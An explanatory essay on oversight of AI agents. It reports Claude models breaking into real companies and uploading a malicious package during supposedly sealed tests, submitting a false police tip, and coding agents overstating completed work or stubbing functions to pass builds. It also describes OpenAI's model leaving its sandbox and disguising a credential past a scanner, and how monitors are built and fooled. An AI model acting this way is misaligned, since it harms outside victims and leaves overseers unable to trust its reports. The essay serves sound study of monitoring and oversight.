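On Monday 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular and the three affected organisations. Two of the three replied that they had not detected anything, as Chan (2026) also reports in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its findings on 30 July. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* that none of the three had noticed, but Anthropic had replies from only two.

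### What Claude did in the six runs

The three incidents came from six runs, all capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve hidden text. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but it could reach the internet.

Four of the runs involved attacks on the same company. Irregular had invented a target whose name matched a real web domain, and when Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the invented company, it attacked the real one. It took passwords and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In September Anthropic added that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which Anthropic had not mentioned in July.

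In another run, Claude Mythos 5 learned that someone at its fictional target regularly installed a Python package that did not exist. It decided to write a malicious program under that name and upload it to PyPI, the public library of Python packages. According to Anthropic, the model reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. PyPI's security systems removed the program after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's leaked credentials to get into its database.

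The remaining run involved an unreleased research model. Its practice target shut down partway through, so the model scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into a real company's application. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

### Random reading and searching with a question

Suppose Anthropic had instead picked transcripts at random and given them to careful readers. If the collection contains k bad runs and the readers get through a fraction p of it, the chance that they open at least one bad run is about

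1 − (1 − p)^k

Each bad run has a 1 − p chance of being left out of the sample, and readers find nothing only if all k are left out. With six bad runs, reading 1 per cent of the collection (1,410 transcripts) gives about a 6 per cent chance of finding at least one. An even chance requires reading about 11 per cent, or 15,400 transcripts. Finding one incident would not have revealed the others. Two of the three incidents involved a single run each, and the third involved four runs against the same company. To find all three, readers would have to open both single runs and at least one of the four. Even if they read half the collection, they would have only a 23 per cent chance of doing so.

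The formula also assumes that readers recognise a bad run when they open it. If they recognise only half of them, the even chance drops to about 29 per cent. The Mythos 5 transcript is easy to misjudge because the model keeps writing that its surroundings are simulated. Anthropic later showed it to one of its monitors, which are AI systems that read transcripts and flag suspicious ones. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because it concluded from the model's reasoning that no real harm was being done. When it was given the instructions, actions and results without the reasoning, it flagged about half.

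Starting with a question improves the odds of finding a bad run because it rules out most of the transcripts before anyone reads them. Contact with the internet, for example, leaves traces that a simple program can look for, such as public web addresses. In a larger search reported in September, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for such traces, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged, about 2 per cent of the total. By then Anthropic knew of seven bad runs. Someone reading transcripts at random would have had to open about 45 million for an even chance of seeing one of the seven.

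Anthropic could have run its July search in May, when the first of these transcripts were already in storage. But someone would have had to suspect that the tests were not sealed as intended, and Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew this.

BTW Media warns against dividing three incidents by 141,006 runs to get a failure rate, because the runs differ in model, test, date and configuration. Three incidents are also too few for such a rate.

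### The incident the search missed

In August, while gathering transcripts to give to METR, Anthropic found a set of tests with internet access that its July search had missed. The tests included another break-in, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was unable to abort its task and attacked a real target.

The wording of Anthropic's September post suggests that this case was not among the 141,006 runs searched, although Infosecurity Magazine reports that the search missed it while scanning them. Those were the runs in which the company believed Claude could have got online, and it scanned the overlooked runs only after they turned up in August. If the case was outside the original set, Anthropic's mistake in July was in choosing which runs to scan, as OpenAI's was when it first selected transcripts for METR.

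Anthropic responded by searching 481 million transcripts. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as serious. This is fairly reassuring, although the reviewer was Claude, and nobody could check 9.2 million of its judgments by hand.

METR's investigation at Anthropic has broader terms than the one at OpenAI. Anthropic agreed to an initial eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and interviews in which employees may share confidential information. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that METR's 5 November report on Anthropic concerns the company's use of AI in its own research and is separate from the inquiry into the hacking incidents. METR's clearest contribution so far was indirect, since Anthropic discovered the January break-in while preparing evidence for METR.

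### Anthropic changes its explanation

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models themselves, because Claude had believed everything it encountered was part of the exercise. A misunderstanding with Irregular had left the machines connected to the internet, and the instructions did not tell Claude which systems were off limits. Nolan attributes the misconfiguration to Irregular, while Anthropic treated the fixes as its own responsibility.

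Nobody disputes the open connection, but in September Anthropic withdrew its claim about what Claude had believed. Anthropic had based the claim on the chain of thought, and wrote that it should not have judged Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Anthropic could check the claim by replaying parts of the transcripts, which METR could not do with OpenAI's deactivated model. It showed each result from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said this about three results, or 1 per cent.

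Anthropic also replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to the malicious upload, adding stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the internet might be real 88 per cent of the time, up from about 11 per cent, but it went ahead with the upload about as often as before. It abandoned the upload only when a line in the results stated that the machine was live and on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated place to upload the program.

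Anthropic's July post said that its newest model stopped of its own accord once it realised that its target was real. Anthropic also replayed the run from that point, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of attempts. The transcript correctly shows that the model stopped, but readers could not have told from it that this may have been luck.

The percentages are uncertain because AI systems graded most of the answers, and in the longer replays a Claude model made up the replies from outside systems. Still, Anthropic now thinks the models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and were willing to risk harm to finish a task. This account is easier to believe because it is less flattering than the one Anthropic gave in July.

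### Visa forms and a false police tip

Anthropic's later, broader searches found a different kind of misconduct. The July review had concentrated on cyber tests with no intended internet access. According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, a Japanese news article, the company later extended the review to tests that use live websites and to its staff's own use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted real forms, ran commands on a server through a software flaw or got around access limits. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the break-ins.

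In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a police page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model filled in the tip form as someone who remembered seeing a person matching the description, although the page described no suspect. The police system marked the message as spam. The police department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

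Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that a model also submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. The department processed none of them.

| What Claude did | When | When Anthropic found it | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | by 9 September |
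| Earliest break-in reported in July | April | 24 July | 27 July |
| One visa application | May | late September | 8 October |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 8 October |
| 19 more visa applications | August | late September | 8 October |

Anthropic took 72 days to notice the transcript of the police tip, twice as long as a letter took between London and Natal in 1878. The transcript already existed when Anthropic began its July review, but Anthropic was searching for escapes from sealed tests, and this test was supposed to use live websites. Anyone who had opened the transcript would have seen a model filling in a form, as it had on other pages.

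Most of the visa applications date from August, after Anthropic had reported the first break-ins. Searching old logs does not prevent an agent's later actions. The White House responded in October by telling AI companies that reporting such incidents was "not optional", but Curi and colleagues note that it did not explain how it would enforce this.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, distinguishes two ways a legislature can supervise government agencies. In a "police patrol", it inspects some of their work on its own initiative. With a "fire alarm", it gives citizens and interest groups the means to notice misconduct and complain, and steps in when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argue that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms because it then spends little time on conduct that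 nobody objects to.

The Colonial Office depended on alarms of this kind from missionaries, merchants and naval captains. Such alarms work badly when the injured party doesn't know anything has happened, or doesn't know whom to tell. At least two of the organisations Claude broke into hadn't noticed the break-in. PyPI's security systems caught the malicious program, but Anthropic learned of the incident from its own transcripts.

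Anthropic calls its July review proactive, and no victim had complained. The review was an unusually thorough patrol, covering every run that Anthropic believed to be relevant, but it was prompted by an alarm at a competitor, OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. Without that disclosure, the transcripts from April might have stayed unread for much longer. Google and Meta have made similar disclosures, and The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst of them in depth, which would make patrols less dependent on alarms at other companies.

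Someone checking the logs during the tests would have had time to prevent harm. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. By Anthropic's count, Mythos 5 reached the internet at its 30th action and did not publish the malicious program until about its 1,400th. Anthropic concedes that real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that the apparent lack of such monitoring was concerning.

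Anthropic has since added a live monitor that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. Outside testing firms must now check that the environment is sealed before every test and watch what the models do throughout. In October, after the false police tip, Anthropic cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring worked.

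## Coding agents that write faster than people can review

OpenAI and Anthropic searched their agents' transcripts because something had gone wrong. Most agents do routine work that nobody investigates, and much of it is programming. The principal here is a developer or manager, who usually sees either the short report an agent writes when it finishes a task or the short description at the top of a pull request, which is a proposed change to a program's code. The changed lines (the "diff") appear below the description. At many firms, a colleague reviews the pull request and approves it or sends it back before anyone merges it into the main program. Even a careful reviewer normally sees only the diff, which shows what the agent produced but not how it produced it or what else it did along the way.

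### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, more than twice as many. By then the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI.

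AI may not explain the whole increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, they found a gain of about 1.46 times. They warn that its exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Reviewers had to handle the full increase, whatever its cause. The company's pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

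| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| a review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| a person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Multiplying these shares by output per developer gives a rough estimate of how much people reviewed. Pull requests with a written human comment rose from about eight per developer per month to about nine, and those that no person reviewed rose from about two to about 14. People were therefore examining roughly as much code as before, while the amount of unexamined code grew sixfold.

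The study measured whether a reviewer commented, but not whether he read the code. A reviewer who approved a change without comment may have studied it and found nothing wrong, or he may not have read it. The median reviewer's commented reviews stayed at about three a month while his approvals without comment roughly doubled, which makes it more likely that he approved at least some changes without reading them.

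Changes that still got a proper human review waited longer for it. In 2026 the slowest tenth took 73 hours or more from first draft to merge, compared with about 63 before the surge. The company kept up by letting more work bypass human reviewers, and late in the study it began to approve some changes automatically.

The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. For a group of contributors it calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. Overall, the gap between AI and other pull requests was much smaller, and it disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. In open-source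 projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI help closed without explicit review.

### What a flat revert rate shows

Despite the thinner review, He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only from 91 to 85 per cent, but this is hard to interpret because lenient reviewers also merge most changes. The share of reverts, changes that undo an earlier change, is better evidence, and it fell slightly. They also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written changes soon afterwards. In the week after such a change, the developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so these developers were apparently just busier.

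If the unreviewed changes had regularly broken the product in obvious ways, someone would have undone them. The flat rate is therefore evidence against the most pessimistic view of skipping review, and the company might reasonably conclude that much of its earlier review had caught little.

But a revert happens only if someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and undoes that change instead of patching it. Reverts therefore miss security holes that no attacker has found yet, and code that works today but will be hard to modify next year. Much of the AI-written code was also new when the study ended in April, since the AI share had risen fastest after November 2025. Bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests in general, but He and colleagues had no access to the company's list of reported faults, so they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old mistakes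 or new ones.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code depends on Bun, bought the project in December 2025. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and that he merged the translation 11 days after starting. He supervised about 50 workflows, programmed loops in which some agents write code and others criticise it. Up to 64 agents worked at once.

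That is about 48,700 lines of source a day. If a reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, which is a guess, each day's share would take about 120 hours. The finished Rust code was longer still, with 1,009,272 lines added in the pull request, or about 15 months of full-time reading at the same rate. In the busiest hour, the agents saved a new batch of changes every five seconds. They wrote about 690 million tokens in total, which would take one person 17 years to read at 250 words a minute.

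Sumner checked the result mainly with tests. Bun already had a large collection of them, written in a language that did not depend on whether Bun was in Zig or Rust, so the same tests could run on both versions. On one Linux system, they made almost 1.4 million checks. He merged the translation only after every test passed on all six platforms he tested, and he made sure that the tests were running and that the agents had not skipped any.

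As a second check, at least two AI reviewers examined each piece of code in a separate session. They saw the diff but none of the writing agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One of them caught a change that compiled cleanly but would have freed the same memory twice.

Sumner also compared many passages of Rust with the original himself and watched the workflows' output for trouble. When he asked the agents to make the code compile, they replaced some of the functions that failed with empty stand-ins. The code then compiled, because a compiler checks only that code is well formed. The agents also began to write long comments justifying their workarounds. Because Sumner had read some of this output, he could fix the process. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

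The rewrite introduced 19 known faults that the tests had missed, all since repaired. In one case, the agents copied a line that Rust runs in the developers' version but leaves out of the version that users get. In another, an agent lowered the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to a temporary value of 270,272, which some real projects reached. The agent had disclosed the shortcut in a comment next to the number, calling it a "nonzero stand-in" until a later phase of the work, but the comment was one line among a million.

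Sumner contrasts these 19 faults with 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the new version fixes. He works for the company that sells the model, and he chose the measures of success. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, independently confirmed his claim that Anthropic ships the new version. Willison searched the Claude Code program on his computer and found the names of 563 Rust source files, some of them recognisably Bun's. His search doesn't show how good the new version is.

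### How accurate are agents' reports?

Sumner did not have to rely on an agent's claim that its work was finished. Most developers have weaker tests, so they depend more on what the agent tells them. Several studies from 2026 compare agents' reports with records of their work. The studies' headline figures range from under 2 per cent to about 80 per cent, largely because they count different things.

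Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) found the lowest rate, in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. They scored 23,247 pull requests by five agents with a simple formula that checked whether the description's length suited the amount of code, whether the agent had changed the types of file it mentioned, and whether the wording suited the type of task. Only 1.7 per cent scored badly. In a smaller set that people examined by hand, the most common mismatch was a description of changes that weren't in the code.

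The formula is crude. It found 55 per cent of the misleading pull requests in a set of 600 that Gong and colleagues had labelled by hand, and it can't show whether a described fix works. But the low rate is plausible, and *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions generally match their diffs. Reviewers can also catch a misdescribed diff fairly easily, because they have the diff in front of them.

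Claims about what an agent did or tested are harder to check, because the evidence is in the transcript. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 agent reports from real sessions with developers against the preceding records. They found that 162 of the reports, or 37 per cent, contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true, since an agent that announces a working fix without checking it is sometimes right.

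Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected, and 69 per cent of these overstated success. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that they would now exist when the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every instruction it was supposed to carry out. Users needed 4.3 further messages on average to sort out such problems. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counted 679 accounts of agents that misreported their actions, about a tenth of its sample, including an agent that had updated only 14 of 15 files. People mostly post such accounts when something has gone wrong, so these figures don't give an error rate.

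The highest figures come from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), which tested twelve models on five tasks that required reading a set of files, such as a security audit of a billing service. Each model could take in all of a task's files at once, and a file counted as read if even one line found only in that file had reached the model. Even so, the agents missed at least one file in 68 per cent of 1,140 runs. In 53 per cent of these incomplete runs the agent claimed to have read everything, and in another 27 per cent it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

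Agents are probably more likely to take shortcuts in long reviews of dull files than in most other work, so it would be wrong to apply these rates to coding in general. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents and found only a few confirmed false claims of completion. For two of the agents, it could also check whether they had run the tests before their final message, and they had in all 288 steps.

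AI companies also measure this behaviour and publish some results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Citing Anthropic's card, the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6 per cent of cases in one test, compared with 65.2 per cent for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet in the tests by Smyth and colleagues, Fable 5 claimed to have completed its review in 39 of the 53 runs it left incomplete. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but a low rate on the company's test may not carry over to a developer's own task.

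Smyth and colleagues also quote Anthropic's admission that another model, Claude Opus 5, "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A subagent is an agent that does part of another agent's work. The developer who reads the final report is two steps from the events, like a minister reading a governor's account of what a district officer told him.

### Error, omission and deception

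The agent in the database case may have been mistaken. It reported what its code was meant to do and had not found out that the code did nothing. Other agents mislead by omission. If an agent reviews 30 of 40 files and lists the faults it found, its report contains nothing false, but the reader will assume that it looked at all 40. Frere's telegram about "further communications" misled in the same way. An agent deceives only if it represents the truth in some way and produces the report in order to hide it.

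A transcript can show that a report was wrong or left something out, but it can rarely show whether the agent meant to mislead. Smyth and colleagues therefore define an overclaim as a statement that the agent's own records contradict, whatever the reason.

Some omission is unavoidable, since a report that mentioned everything would be as long as the transcript. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that agents' reports mentioned about one action in eleven, however well or badly the session had gone. It also found that the further agents departed from the plans they had written beforehand, the more their reports resembled those plans instead of the work they had done. The reports were therefore least reliable about how the work was done in the sessions where a principal most needed to know.

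The mistakes also favour the agent. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the records of their work. All nine reports that the records contradicted had claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion was wrong about it. If the errors were random, some agents would have reported failure after succeeding. The numbers are small, but they suggest a bias towards claiming success. Training could produce this bias without any intent to deceive if it rewarded confident reports. A principal can therefore believe an agent that admits failure and check one that claims success.

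### If the principal can test the result

The Bun port suggests a good answer to the worry about oversight bandwidth. A principal who can test what an agent has produced may not need to read the transcript, or even the report. The length of the transcript does not affect how long a test takes to run, and an overconfident report does not affect the result. A failed test can also block a change automatically. OpenAI's alert in June needed an employee to understand it and someone with authority to stop the run, whereas Sumner's tests could hold up the merge even if nobody had read the agents' reasoning. Colonial ministers in London had no comparable test to find out whether the Zulu king was about to attack Natal.

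But Bun was an unusually favourable case. Its developers had built up the tests over years, and the old program showed what the new one should do in almost any situation. Most pull requests add or change behaviour, so there is no earlier version to copy, and the agent often writes the new tests along with the code. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, the agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, as their tasks required. If an agent misunderstands what the developer wants, it can repeat the mistake in both the code and the test, and the test will pass.

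An agent may also try to pass the test without doing the task, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did when they tried to fool the scorer. The empty functions in the Bun port were a milder example. Sumner had good reason to check for himself that the tests were running, and this took very little reading compared with the full record.

### Side effects and quality

A test of the result usually shows whether the agent did what the principal asked, but not what else it did. In the invented run with the full server disk, a test of free space would have passed even though the invoices were gone. A test for missing invoices would have caught the mistake, but a developer who thought to write one would probably have mentioned the invoices in his instruction. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) gives a real example, in which a user asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs and it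 bought a dozen. A test of whether it had found cheap eggs would not have detected the purchase.

The log is better than the test for catching side effects like these, because it includes actions that nobody thought to test for. A run may contain thousands of steps but only a few payments, deletions or messages to other people, so a reviewer who thinks to search for them can check them quickly.

It is hard to tell from the test or the log whether people will be able to maintain the code. About 4 per cent of Bun's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the language's usual memory guarantees don't fully apply, and Sumner expects his team to reduce this over time. Sumner argues that anyone who understood the old code will understand the new, since the agents translated it almost line by line. That seems right for Bun, but it relies on knowledge the team gained by writing the original.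 At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI had written most of the code by the end of the study, and nobody was reviewing about a third of the pull requests. If one of those unreviewed changes fails in two years, the company may have no employee who ever understood it. He and colleagues recommend that companies keep track of which code people no longer review.

Testing is hardest when the result is a report, as with a security audit. An audit that lists four faults looks the same whether the code contains four or nine. Smyth and colleagues dealt with this by planting faults and checking whether the agents found them. A principal could do the same, but only with kinds of fault he can think of.

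Their other check tested whether an agent had opened every file, and it needed no planted faults. A program compared the text in the agent's tool results with the files in the task, so no person or AI system had to read the transcript. Developers could check other specific claims in the same way, such as that the tests ran after the last code change. A statement like "customer data was not affected" is harder to check, because someone first has to work out which of the deleted files held customer data.

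## AI monitors that read the logs for people

A simple program can't tell which of an agent's deleted files held customer data, but another AI system can read the transcript and make a judgment. Developers have built such monitors because people don't have time to read all the logs. The monitor reads every transcript and people read only those it flags, so a firm needs only enough staff to review the flagged transcripts.

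### From transcript to pause

In the invented run, where an agent deleted a folder of invoices to free disk space, the program that runs the agent might copy each new transcript entry to a monitor. The monitor is a language model with its own instructions to check whether the agent is doing anything that its user did not want or that breaks a safety rule. It reads the order to leave customer data alone, the listing with "invoices_2025" on its fourteenth line, and the delete command, then returns a score of 85 out of 100 and a sentence of explanation. The score is above the firm's threshold of 80, so the system alerts whoever is on call. That person opens the transcript at the marked entry, decides whether the alert is real, and either stops the agent or lets it continue.

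By then the agent has deleted the invoices, because no one checked the command before it ran. A developer can avoid this by holding risky commands until a monitor has checked them. OpenAI's coding tool Codex offers such a check, called auto-review. When a command needs extra permissions, a second model examines it first, then blocks it or asks the user. Apollo Research's Watcher, which went on sale in February 2026, also checks a coding agent's actions before they run, according to Inc. Russia. Checking every command would slow the agent down, so someone has to decide in advance which commands are risky. A check that covers only requests for extra permissions would not have stopped the agent on the full server if it already had permission to delete folders.

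### A thousand false alarms

Even a very accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms, because harmful runs are rare. Suppose a large firm has a million runs a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. Reviewers then receive 9 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. At 15 minutes each, these take about 250 hours, or 32 people working eight-hour days. The share of alerts that are real, which statisticians call precision, is

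(h × c) ÷ (h × c + (N − h) × f)

where N is the number of runs, h the number of harmful ones, c the share of harmful runs the monitor catches and f the share of harmless runs it flags. Here that is 9 ÷ 1,009, or less than 1 per cent. A reviewer who handles 32 alerts a day would see a real one about every three and a half days, and might well have stopped expecting one.

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | Hours of review a day | Share of alerts that are real |
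|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 2,502 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 252 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 27 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 5 | 47% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would reduce the number of reviewers needed from 32 to four. Raising the share of harmful runs caught from 90 to 99 per cent would find about one more harmful run each day, but it wouldn't reduce the reviewers' work. The firm could reduce false alarms by raising the monitor's threshold, but with a threshold of 90 the monitor would have missed the invoices.

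It can also add a second stage. Suppose a fast first monitor catches 95 per cent of harmful runs and flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. A slower, better monitor then examines the 10,000 or so flagged runs, keeps 95 per cent of the real cases and dismisses 99 per cent of the false ones. People still get 9 real alerts, but only 100 false ones. Watcher works roughly this way, with a fast general filter that passes suspicious activity to a more specialised check. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes "multi-stage automated investigators" in OpenAI's new system.

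Reviewers may need more than the 15 minutes allowed for each alert. Scale AI's *Detecting and Evaluating Agent Sabotage* describes an experiment with 2025 models in which people spent an average of 103 minutes on each transcript. At that speed, the 1,009 alerts would keep about 217 people busy. People were also worse than the best AI monitor at detecting sabotage. Given one sabotaged run and one harmless run, the monitor would rate the sabotaged one as more suspicious 87 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. However, to catch most of the sabotage, the monitor would have wrongly flagged more than a fifth of harmless actions. Monitors have improved since, but a firm would need a far lower rate of false alarms before it could rely on one across a million runs.

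### The monitor OpenAI built for long runs

OpenAI built one of its monitors after a model misbehaved inside the company. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the model, a general-purpose one that could work alone for very long periods. In one test, staff told it to post its results only on the messaging service Slack. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and published them on GitHub, a public site for code, because the test's instructions said to do so. In another case, it disguised a login credential to get it past an automatic scanner and explained this in its comments to the user.

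OpenAI paused access to the model and concluded that checking actions one at a time was no longer enough, because each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. The new monitor reads the whole run as it develops. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model continues. The user knows best what he asked for, but he also wants the task finished, and may be more forgiving than a security team when an agent oversteps its instructions to finish it.

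To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misconduct than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One missed command would have killed every process on one machine that the model had permission to kill. It timed out before it could run, so the low rating may be partly due to luck. The replays are also approximate, since the model does not always repeat its misconduct.

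OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less often. Its account does not include the number of alerts or false alarms, so readers cannot use it to place this monitor in the table above.

OpenAI published this on 20 July, the day it linked its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The monitor covered staff use of one model, but the attack came from research tests.

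A day later, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher into OpenAI to test its internal monitoring. They estimated that the system could monitor between 75 and 94 per cent of internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. If the invented firm's monitor covered that share of runs, and the harmful runs were spread evenly, it would catch an average of 6.8 to 8.5 of them a day instead of 9. Harm is unlikely to be spread so evenly, though, and in July it came from a part of OpenAI with little monitoring.

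The two researchers also found weaknesses that agents could in principle have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor or to exceed their permissions. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI says it has since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not checked the fixes. The researchers assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive passages from the summary, and METR and Redwood were not free to disclose that it had done so.

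### Thirty minutes to raise the alarm

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set a goal of monitoring every run in which a model has tools, including training runs and tests. The monitors examine each model's chain of thought, commands and sequence of actions for signs of misconduct such as deception, data theft or attempts to bypass a safeguard. The company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a flag. For the most severe alerts, it pages someone at any hour. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

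An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after a flag, even if everyone met the targets. A response within an hour would have been fast enough for the attack on Hugging Face, which took almost 13 hours to escalate, but it would be far too slow to prevent a deletion or any other harm that a single command can do.

The new rule mainly helps when staff are unsure. Under it, the responders who let the run continue on 27 June would have had to show that the alert was false, when in fact it was correct. But a responder who thinks odd behaviour is normal in a hacking test could still dismiss a real alert as a false alarm.

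The pause also depends on people responding. In August OpenAI was still building a system to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page. In the alleged escape of 20 September, the alert came quickly, but people took another two hours to step in.

OpenAI argues that tools it already had would have detected the July attack. The agents in the tests ran without auto-review. OpenAI later applied auto-review to a set of the July runs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. This is useful evidence that auto-review can recognise such actions, but OpenAI already knew these runs were bad, and it calls the experiments preliminary.

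It also gives no false-alarm rate with this result, which is a particular problem here because ExploitGym asks agents to attack software. OpenAI says that the separate filters it uses for customers would have flagged answers on this test as unsafe, presumably including those from agents that were doing what it had asked. From such an alert, the on-call staff would have learned only that a hacking test was under way, which they had already worked out on 27 June. They needed a monitor that could distinguish an attack on the assigned target from an attack on Hugging Face. Auto-review may be able to do this, but someone would have to run it on honest attempts too to show that it can.

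### What METR found at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives an earlier, outside assessment to compare with OpenAI's accounts of its own monitors. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and to private information about how they monitored those models. METR assessed whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust.

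METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment if the company had actively investigated. This is reassuring only if something prompts the company to investigate. The routine monitors had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied and it was possible to disable or fool them.

METR tested such monitors at Anthropic, where one of its researchers spent some weeks playing a misbehaving model. The researcher got past the existing monitors with modest effort, but METR thinks the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Unlike the researcher, the models of early 2026 could not do long chains of reasoning without writing them out where a monitor could read them, so METR concluded that they would find it very hard to evade the monitors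 as the researcher did.

The companies could have withdrawn from the project without public notice, and METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. The option to withdraw and these omissions probably made the report somewhat more favorable to the companies, so its criticism of the monitors is easier to believe than its reassurance, which also depends on models continuing to reason in readable text.

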